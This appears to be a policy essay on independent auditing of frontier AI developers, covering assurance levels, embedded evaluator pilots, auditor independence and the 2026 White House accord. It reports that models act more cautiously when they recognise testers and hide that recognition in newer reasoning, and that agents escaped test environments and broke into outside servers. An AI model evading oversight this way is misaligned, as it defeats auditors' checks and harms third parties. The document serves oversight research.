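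Suppose a developer requires its safety team to approve every release, but staff ignored this rule for 2 of the last 20. The developer is also secretly training a model for its own use. At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks on the newest public model and accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might find that the model writes working attack code, or that a safety filter fails basic tests. They would also notice if the company had no written rule about releases.

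But the auditors would probably not learn that staff had broken the rule, because they mostly see documents that describe how releases should work. They would have no reason to suspect that the secret model exists. They could also miss an ability that only an expert can bring out. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count work this limited as an audit.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. By repeating some of the company's tests, they can find out whether it reported only the favourable results. They also check whether staff followed the company's rules. If 2 of 20 releases skipped approval, auditors who check 5 releases at random have about a 45% chance of including at least one of those 2, and auditors who check 10 have about a 76% chance.

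However, if managers know which releases broke the rule and steer the auditors towards the others, the chance falls to zero. AAL-2 auditors assume that their sample is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They can therefore detect carelessness in the areas they examine, but would probably miss a long-running cover-up or the secret model.

At AAL-3, the company no longer controls which evidence the auditors see. The auditors can examine all 20 releases and follow new ones as they happen. They also check the company's declared projects against its computing records, where the secret model would show up as computing use not accounted for by any declared project. To hide it, the company would have to forge its records or corrupt the monitoring. AAL-3 auditors could miss such sophisticated deception, because they assume that the monitoring works and that at least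 one auditor is honest and competent.

AAL-4 auditors prepare for a company with large resources that takes every opportunity to cheat. It might tamper with its chips so that they report less work than they do. The auditors would take apart samples of the hardware, inspect sites without warning and pay whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. Several teams with no shared dependencies would each verify the results. The auditors should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs. They could still miss a method of cheating that nobody has thought of, or an unknown flaw in the cryptography that protects the records.

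Limited and reasonable assurance in accountancy differ mainly in how much work the auditor does, but the AALs also differ in how much dishonesty the auditor is prepared for. Even AAL-2 auditors should therefore not suggest that they have ruled out fraud. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" because they think it might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, when neither would take the other's word.

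The two highest levels are difficult to reach because auditors have to show that they have seen everything important. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature in moments. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove a claim about its model without revealing the model, but they are still too slow for the largest systems. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related tool for confidential testing, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

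### Recommendations and forecasts

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, perhaps those that, within the past year, had a system no more than three months behind the best available. They don't say who should undergo AAL-3 or AAL-4 audits, but they want the leading companies to begin pilots. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

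AAL-1 was already possible in January. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside tests that AI companies already commission. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples.

AAL-2 seems to be arriving later than forecast. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, still described most outside evaluations as tests through external interfaces before release. It recommended "embedded assessments", in which outsiders get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed embedding evaluators earlier that month, and leaders of other frontier developers made similar commitments. More than 100 signatories of an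 open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), called on all frontier companies to do the same.

The first results have been more modest. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

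OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's safety pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that the pilot falls short of the promise, though he welcomed the choice of partners. The limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

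The pilots fall somewhere between the lowest two AALs. Transluce's six weeks would fit AAL-1, but its close examination of the company's own tests is more typical of AAL-2. Apollo's four months would fit AAL-2, though its access may not. None of the pilots is close to AAL-3, in which auditors stay for years and can examine whatever they choose. Brundage and colleagues made the early 2027 date for AAL-3 conditional on significant investment beginning soon, and that date now looks too optimistic.

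### Why findings expire

Configuration drift can make an auditor's finding out of date soon after the audit. Like Gomez and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review each part of a company as often as it tends to change. They suggest examining governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. A training run, release or incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the settings of the live service and the ways people use it.

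Suppose an auditor completes a yearly governance review in January and concludes that the developer's release process works. In March, the developer releases a more capable model, which triggers a review of whether staff followed that process. The auditor tests the model and certifies it on condition that its filters stay at their current strictness.

In May, the monitoring software detects that the developer has relaxed a filter for some customers. The software cannot determine whether the change is dangerous, so it alerts the auditor, who suspends the certificate and tests the model again. If a sales manager ordered the change without asking the safety team, the auditor also has reason to doubt January's conclusion.

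Monitoring software alone would not have shown why the filter changed, and with only a yearly review, customers would have relied on an outdated certificate until the following January. Yearly reviews are still needed to find problems that set off no alarm, such as safety staff gradually becoming reluctant to object to a release.

For such a scheme to work, each certificate has to state the conditions under which it holds, including the model version and its safety settings, and which changes would suspend it. Information security certificates and aviation approvals already work in a similar way. Accountants have thresholds for deciding whether a misstatement is material, but there is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change to an AI system. A strict threshold could suspend certificates every week, while a lax one could allow ten small changes to add up to a large one without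 a retest.

GovAI recommends continuous embedded assessments, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. At the release pace Gomez and colleagues cite, each new model might get roughly one report. The assessments would cover how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

Settings can change long before the next quarterly report, so the report can't replace monitoring. But monitoring gives an auditor little more than alerts unless someone can explain them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators combine access to internal systems with interviews and document review. They could then ask the engineer who relaxed a filter about the change and look up who approved it.

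### Complement or replacement?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but does not replace them. A company's own staff know its systems and how they were built, while outsiders bring independence, specialist skills and a fresh view.

The report describes three functions for outsiders. They can confirm the company's work by repeating its tests, checking its methods or reviewing its whole safety argument. For example, they might notice that a test meant to measure whether a model could help make a biological weapon instead measures general knowledge of microbiology. They can also test the company's conclusions with their own methods, including deliberate attacks on its safeguards. Finally, they can supplement the company's staff with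 expertise it lacks, for instance in biosecurity. This is closer to advice than to assurance, because the outsiders help produce the company's assessment.

Hardly anybody disputes that outsiders complement internal checks, and Brundage and colleagues say this about their audits. The disagreement is over who decides when outsiders come in and how much they see. The Forum recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" and describes developers as choosing the timing and depth. It also suggests that light confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold. This is reasonable if the company has judged that distance correctly, but a company that has underestimated its model would also choose a light check.

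The Forum's first concern is secrecy. It wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to show first that they can protect it. A detailed description of a safeguard could help someone evade it. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, which a competitor might want. An evaluator could also misuse a version of the model without safeguards.

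Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model in depth without taking a copy of it. They could test it through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the company's servers, or practise on a mock model and submit their code for the company to run. For full white-box access, they could work in a secure room at the company under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear facilities already receive similar visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, because rival developers regularly try to hire them.

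This reply is stronger for on-site work than for remote access. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible enough for a rigorous audit and fully secure. They also doubt whether companies can hold auditors to security rules as firmly as they hold their own employees. OpenAI's pilots are on site, and its protocols include a secure environment on the premises.

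The practical objections to external audits are harder to dismiss. According to the Forum, repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may never give exactly the same results because a model's answers vary. Few organisations can do the work well, and they design their tests so differently that their results are hard to compare. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would shorten negotiations over terms, and that each company should have one person to coordinate with the evaluators.

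Charnock and colleagues also argue that companies' willingness to undergo voluntary assessments suggests that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks. But that willingness suggests only that companies find the access they already give worthwhile, and deeper access would have greater drawbacks for them.

Developers' public statements have moved towards deeper access since the Forum's report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that independent assessments are critical and protect against blind spots. The access that company leaders promised in September 2026 goes well beyond the minimum information an assessor needs. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little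 influence on decisions.

### Do the tests keep pace with the models?

Even with good access, auditors may be using outdated tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, sending a question as a user would. Testing an AI agent this way may reveal little about what it would do over hours of work with access to other software. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, which would make its score misleading. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to keep auditors' tests or train on them without permission. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in their tests to help show later whether a model was trained on them.

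Too few people are available to write better tests. Kahn reports that few people combine the necessary technical and governance skills, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away. Miles Brundage, who now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, suggests mixed teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, nonprofits and universities. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. That requirement would make it very hard to staff AAL-3 audits of several companies at once.

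A more fundamental problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to give more cautious answers and longer, more critical reasoning when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. Earlier work by Apollo Research and OpenAI also found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

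Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2% of conversations with malicious users, but in only 0.1% when it takes the user for a tester. In 1,000 tests, an auditor would expect to see one failure instead of 20. Running 10,000 tests would measure the 0.1% more precisely but would not reveal the 2%. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* credits black-box audits with results that are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That guarantee no longer holds if models can recognise auditors.

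Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to. In newer models, the reasoning no longer shows such recognition. An auditor with only black-box access, even one who can read the model's reasoning, may therefore be unable to tell a safe model from one that behaves safely only when it recognises an auditor.

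White-box access might help, because auditors could look inside the model for signs that it has identified a test, much as they could look for signs that it has identified a user's politics. But if they found none, they might have missed them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to plan very sophisticated ways of undermining an audit. The small average effects Transluce found don't show that models can do this now, but auditors can no longer safely assume that a model behaves the same way whoever is asking.

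Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed, for example by reviewing ordinary conversations with users. Continuous monitoring could provide these samples, and auditors could compare them with their test results. If a model is noticeably less cautious with real users, the tests have probably understated the risk. Steinhardt is not convinced that reviewing random conversations is enough, because it doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems.

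## What makes an external auditor independent?

An external auditor is independent to the extent that the company it audits can't influence its findings. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of bargaining power over the terms. Apollo Research and Transluce, for example, can work inside OpenAI only because OpenAI agreed to let them in. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model therefore has a reason to avoid findings that might annoy the company.

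An external auditor's independence depends on at least five things: who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls publication, and whether the auditor helped design what it is checking. An auditor can be independent in only some of these respects.

### Two audits of hiring software

HireVue and pymetrics, which sell software for screening job applicants, each commissioned an outside audit. HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the audit covered the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue controlled how the public heard about the results, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting the findings.

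The pymetrics audit was more open. The auditors examined the company's code, tested the software on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results. But pymetrics paid for the study and helped frame its questions, and several pymetrics employees were among its authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reports that many researchers signed an open letter criticising the company for marketing the study as a "third-party audit".

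Limiting an audit's scope can mislead customers even when every finding is accurate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers may mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai also questions how objective a firm can be about safety controls it helped design. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, complains that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors without defining who qualifies.

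A company can also weaken a test by learning what is in it. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers. Even if a developer never trains a model on such questions, it could use them to choose between versions of its model, and the chosen version's score would overstate its ability.

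If a company chooses its auditors and decides which reports to publish, it can get a misleading result even from honest auditors. Suppose the lender's system misjudges 5.2% of loans, slightly over its limit of 5%. An auditor who tests a random 2,000 loans has about a 37% chance of finding 100 errors or fewer and passing the system. If the lender commissions four such audits, there is about an 84% chance that at least one passes the system, and the lender can publish that one and keep the others confidential. Raji and colleagues propose a registry of all audit reports, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers, which would reveal the other three.

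An external audit may differ little in practice from a company checking itself when the company selects and pays the auditor, decides the audit's scope and what the auditor can access, and has few obligations once the audit is over.

### What payment does to findings

Even an ordinary fee can influence an auditor. Suppose a developer pays $1 million a year for an AAL-2 audit, and a harsh report would make the developer 30 percentage points more likely to hire someone else next year. The harsh report would then cost the auditor $300,000 in expected income. As Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, a contract that forbids payment by results doesn't remove this incentive, because the auditor can still lose future work or access.

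Other industries provide plenty of evidence of this problem, much of which Raji and colleagues review. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and they are less likely to go back to an emissions-testing station that fails their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services are more likely to pass cars that exceed the limits. Consultants who advise a company on executive pay recommend a higher salary for its chief executive when they also sell the company something else. But one study found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of the independent reports that accounting firms write for takeover targets.

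The strongest evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired and paid their own auditors as usual. Auditors of the other factories received their fees from a common pool, and their reports were more accurate. But the trial also assigned these auditors to factories at random and rechecked some of their measurements, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

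Familiarity can bias auditors too. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before. However, an auditor who returns also knows the company better. This trade-off is unusually strong for evaluators embedded at an AI developer, because months of working alongside the staff give them both knowledge and friendships.

Financial dependence is especially hard to avoid in frontier AI because there are so few clients. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. A firm that audited five frontier developers for equal fees, and did no other work, would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. A nonprofit evaluator that accepts no fees would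 avoid this problem but would still depend on developers for access.

### Financial auditing before and after the PCAOB

Before 2002, American accountants largely regulated themselves. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services. Many people think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the accounting practices that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. In response to Enron and other scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of public companies.

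The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audits and can punish auditors. Independence rules forbid auditors from helping to prepare the accounts they will audit, and the Act requires audit firms to rotate the partner who leads each audit. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although the Act moved the choice from managers to a committee of the board. The reform mostly left the payment arrangement in place and made it riskier for an auditor to do what the client wants.

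There is some evidence that inspection improves audits. One study found that certain auditors of foreign companies, whom the PCAOB could not inspect, produced lower-quality audits than auditors it could inspect. Another found that inspections improved quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. The evidence for rotating audit partners is less clear. One study found few benefits overall, but companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a new partner took over, which suggests that a fresh look can help.

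Public companies spend an average of $2.2 million each to comply with the Act's reporting requirements, according to one estimate. The PCAOB does not publish certain deficiencies it finds in an audit firm if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to improve, but investors may never learn about the deficiencies. Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing had descended into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. The PCAOB had existed for about six years by then, so if they are right, inspecting auditors is not enough to cancel out the effect of being paid by the companies they audit.

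An AI equivalent of the PCAOB would have a harder job because AI auditors have no agreed criteria for frontier systems, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors can compare an audit with detailed accounting and auditing rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor could repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match. This would detect a careless or biased auditor, but the developer would have to give access to its systems twice.

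### Rules, payments and credentials

The main proposals for AI differ in whether they change who selects and pays the auditor or only who checks the auditor's work.

| Proposal | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and cooling-off periods | The company | The company | Anyone who reads the disclosures |
| Common fund | The fund's administrator, or the company | Industry, insurers or government | Depends on the fund |
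| Accreditation | The company | The company | An accreditation body |
| Oversight board like the PCAOB | Usually the company | Usually the company | The board |
| Government-licensed verifiers | The company, from a list | The company | The government |
| Public auditors | The government | Taxpayers, or industry through fees | Legislators, courts and the public |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to introduce. Brundage and colleagues want a public register of auditors' financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms in either direction. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, so barring all of them could leave too few auditors. Under the proposal, other members of the team could keep their shares if they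 disclosed them, and someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

Disclosure lets a reader discount a suspicious report, but the report may still be wrong. Changing who pays the auditor addresses the incentive more directly. The money could come from business customers, insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. An insurer would want an accurate report because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. But this applies only to harms the insurer would have to pay for, and a catastrophe might be too large or uncertain to insure. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because there is so little evidence, but in January 2026 they wanted to see progress towards an alternative by the end of the year.

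Accreditation concerns competence as well as independence. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system (its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI). ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on a general standard for certification bodies that forbids them to sell consultancy on management systems. An accreditation body can use these requirements to check the certifiers that audit companies.

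This arrangement addresses the problem of auditors checking what they helped design, but the company still normally chooses and pays its certifier. The certificate also covers less than a customer might assume. If the recruitment firm had one, it would show that the firm had a system for managing AI risks, but not that its tool treated foreign graduates fairly.

Accreditation is common where companies hire their own auditors. Raji and colleagues compared ten regimes for third-party audits, on subjects from organic food to nursing homes. The audited company selects and pays the auditor in six of the ten, and all six require accreditation. Evidence on whether credentials improve quality is mixed. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more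 accurate and consistent. But several studies found that changing the licensing requirements for accountants had no meaningful effect on their work.

It is also hard to accredit auditors when nobody has defined their role. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, and found that over half the documents specified no explicit role for an auditor. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

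In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting assurance firms, and judged professional certification the most promising place to begin. It planned to bring together interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on the information that assurance firms need from their clients. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The plan should make competent auditors easier to identify, but it does little to change how they are paid, so a certified professional with one large client still has a financial reason to keep that client happy.

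### Boards, licences and public auditors

Manheim and colleagues think fixed standards for AI audits can do harm because they multiply, conflict and quickly go out of date. ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained image generation in less than a year, so an audit standard written for its first version would soon have missed much of what it could do. They also think standards written by the industry lack credibility. They propose an AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising its expectations and involve the public as well as developers, auditors and governments. Auditors would examine how a company develops its systems, as inspectors do in the drug and nuclear industries, and also its safety culture.

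A board like this could reduce a company's control over scope, since an auditor could refuse a narrow assignment by citing the standard. For that to work, the board would need some power over auditors. Brundage and colleagues emphasize this power more, and want their "auditor of auditors" to inspect audits, issue fines and revoke credentials. Raji and colleagues would also let a board decide whether to require rotation and whether to forbid auditors to sell other services.

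The AI and audit industries would both have an interest in controlling such a board. Brundage and colleagues suggest funding the board from varied sources, drawing many of its members from outside both industries, and giving several governments a role in appointing and removing members. These are reasonable protections, though a board that answers to several governments might be slow to act when those governments disagree.

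Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed giving private verifiers a larger role through "regulatory markets". A government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private organisations to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these organisations, and the government could withdraw a licence if the organisation performed badly. Private verifiers could probably pay higher salaries than a government agency and update their methods faster.

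The weakness is that companies would choose their verifier from the list. Emissions-testing stations are also private businesses that check compliance with a public standard, and they compete partly on leniency. A government could prevent this by rechecking a random sample of each verifier's work, but it would then need many of the experts that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary. It would also struggle to judge how well verifiers guard against rare disasters, because one that missed a serious risk might have a perfect record for years.

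The remaining option is for a public body to do the audit. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, to see when governments do this. Public bodies tend to be more involved when a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, a company's claims are expensive to verify, the audit uses sensitive information, or there are only a few companies to audit. In aviation, public bodies help to develop the audit, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are numerous and relatively harmless, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body oversees the auditors.

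Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to AI by dividing up the work:

- Public bodies, or experts they appoint, should be directly involved in tests that need grey-box or white-box access and concern critical risks, such as help with biological weapons.
- Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of governance and security, as well as black-box tests, because these are more standardised or involve less sensitive information.

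A comparison of nine regimes includes a rough estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. The comparison did not measure whether the regimes were effective, so it shows how governments have divided audit work in the past, not whether that division made anyone safer. AI is also an unusual case because governments may want to use the most capable models or help their own country's companies compete. A public auditor doesn't depend on a developer for fees, but it could face pressure from ministers who want the developer to succeed.

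### Auditors whom no company hired

All these proposals assume that somebody has commissioned an audit, but some of the best-known findings about AI came from people who investigated without being asked. The news organisation ProPublica analyzed a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested facial recognition for years, but according to Raji and colleagues, it began measuring differences between demographic groups only after *Gender Shades*, an outside study of commercial systems. NIST then found that misidentification could be up to 100 times as common among Asian and African American people as among white men.

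Raji and colleagues argue that policy has neglected such outsiders. They are unusually independent because the company has not selected or paid them and can't set their questions. They may also investigate matters that a company has little reason to examine. For example, the maker of a policing tool attends to what police officers want from it, but the people being policed may have different concerns. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) similarly describes audits by researchers and civil society as vital to oversight in the EU.

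Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people whose work related to AI audits, 56 of whom had taken part in one. They distinguish employees, contractors hired by the company, and outsiders with no contract. No employee reported lacking necessary access to the data or technical parts of the system, but 58% of contractors and 50% of outsiders did. Employees and contractors often could not disclose their results, while outsiders generally could. The percentages are imprecise because the subgroups were very small, with only 11 outsiders, but the results suggest that auditors often give up freedom to publish in exchange for access.

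Independent auditors could not always get companies to act on their findings. Of those surveyed, 80% had recommended changes that never happened, and 65% said companies would not commit to fixing the problems auditors found. Almost all (95%) wanted the law to require audits, and 82% wanted mandatory disclosure of at least some results. Accrediting auditors was among the least popular ideas, although Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend considering it. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, worried that official definitions of an audit would be too narrow. A strict accreditation scheme might also exclude the journalists and campaigners who found problems that accredited firms had missed.

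Outsiders face legal risks that hired auditors mostly avoid. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements. Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German group, with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed organisations that had scrutinised it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, has worried people who collect data from websites in breach of the sites' terms of service. One federal court ruled that research into discrimination by algorithms did not violate the act, but a journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that it was still a concern.

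Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours" that would protect both hired auditors and outside researchers who test in good faith. These would cover lawsuits and account suspensions, either of which can end a project. Testers would have to handle their findings responsibly, and anyone who stole data or published instructions for an attack would lose the protection. Developers could offer much of this now by publishing rules for testing and promising not to retaliate. A law would be more dependable, because a company could change its own rules after an embarrassing report.

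Auditors also need access to systems, which legal protection doesn't provide. Raji and colleagues want approved outsiders to be able to test systems without taking a copy, as when companies let NIST run facial recognition tests through a controlled interface. They would include public interest groups, law firms and journalists among these outsiders, because academics may favour new questions over ones that matter to the people affected. If a company decided whom to approve, it would regain the power to select its auditors, so an oversight board seems better placed to decide.

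People affected by AI systems can also tell auditors where to look. Raji and colleagues recommend a national incident reporting system, like those for drug side effects and aviation. Complaints can be good evidence. In a study of nursing homes, they predicted the results of later inspections. But residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems in their streets, and the same could be true of people harmed by an algorithm. Many would not know that an algorithm had made a decision about them, so Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend a duty to notify them.

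In the recruitment example, a foreign graduate could report a low score only after learning that software had produced it. An outside researcher could then collect similar complaints, but would still need the employer's records to find that it shortlisted only 8% of foreign graduates.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Hired auditors also depend on the company's employees to answer their questions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked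 on it.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

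The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says that OpenAI told Korbak orally that the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says that OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove when asked. Balesni believes that the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three say that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and they deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

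The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI has not said which information the researchers mishandled, and most of what is known about the reasons it gave them comes from the researchers. The stated reasons also differ from person to person, so even if Korbak's account is accurate, contact with METR may not explain the other two dismissals. A company is entitled to discipline someone who gives an auditor material the auditor should not have, such as another company's secrets or details that would help an attacker.

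But the case reveals a gap in the usual rules on independence, which protect the auditor from the company but leave the employee who explains the records to the auditor under the company's control. If other employees believe, rightly or not, that Korbak lost a job for talking to METR, they may give the next evaluator shorter answers. The evaluator would have the same contractual access and might not notice. The three researchers say that colleagues are already afraid to speak up. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors, but OpenAI did include METR among its partners for embedded assessments in November.

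A written agreement between the developer and the auditor could make such disputes less likely. It could list what the auditor's contact may share, name somebody to decide doubtful cases quickly, and let the auditor speak to other employees without a manager present. It could also require the company to explain its reasons to the auditor and an independent board committee if it wanted to dismiss the contact during an audit or soon afterwards. The committee could review evidence that the company wanted to keep confidential. The safe harbours that Brundage and colleagues propose are for auditors and researchers who test a company's systems, so employees who help them would need separate protection.

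## How do current laws and agreements divide oversight?

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes most parts of a layered model: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The European Union and three American states have binding laws, most of which require less outside checking than the accord but let public authorities fine a company or, in the EU, take its product off the market.

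### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not. It is formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the administration calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order from the same day that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. The accord therefore applies to today's models, despite its name.

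Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers that each company agreed to create:

- Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
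- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the concern about models breaking into systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

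Suppose a developer has software that should alert staff whenever a model reaches the internet from a test environment. The internal team stages 50 such escapes, and the software catches 46. The external auditor stages 50 of a different kind, and the software catches only 30. The board committee receives both reports, so it can ask why the internal team's escapes were much easier to catch. If the auditor reported only to the managers who run the software, the directors might never hear about the second test.

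But the committee could not tell from the accord whether either result was a failure. The accord sets no minimum catch rate, and "as intended" depends on what the company intended, so a developer that aimed to catch half of all escapes would pass both tests.

### How the accord compares with the three lines model

Most of the accord fits the three lines model. The staff who run the controls are the first line, the board committee belongs to the governing body, and the external auditor is what the IIA calls an external assurance provider. The accord is stricter than the IIA's model about external assurance because every signatory must have it.

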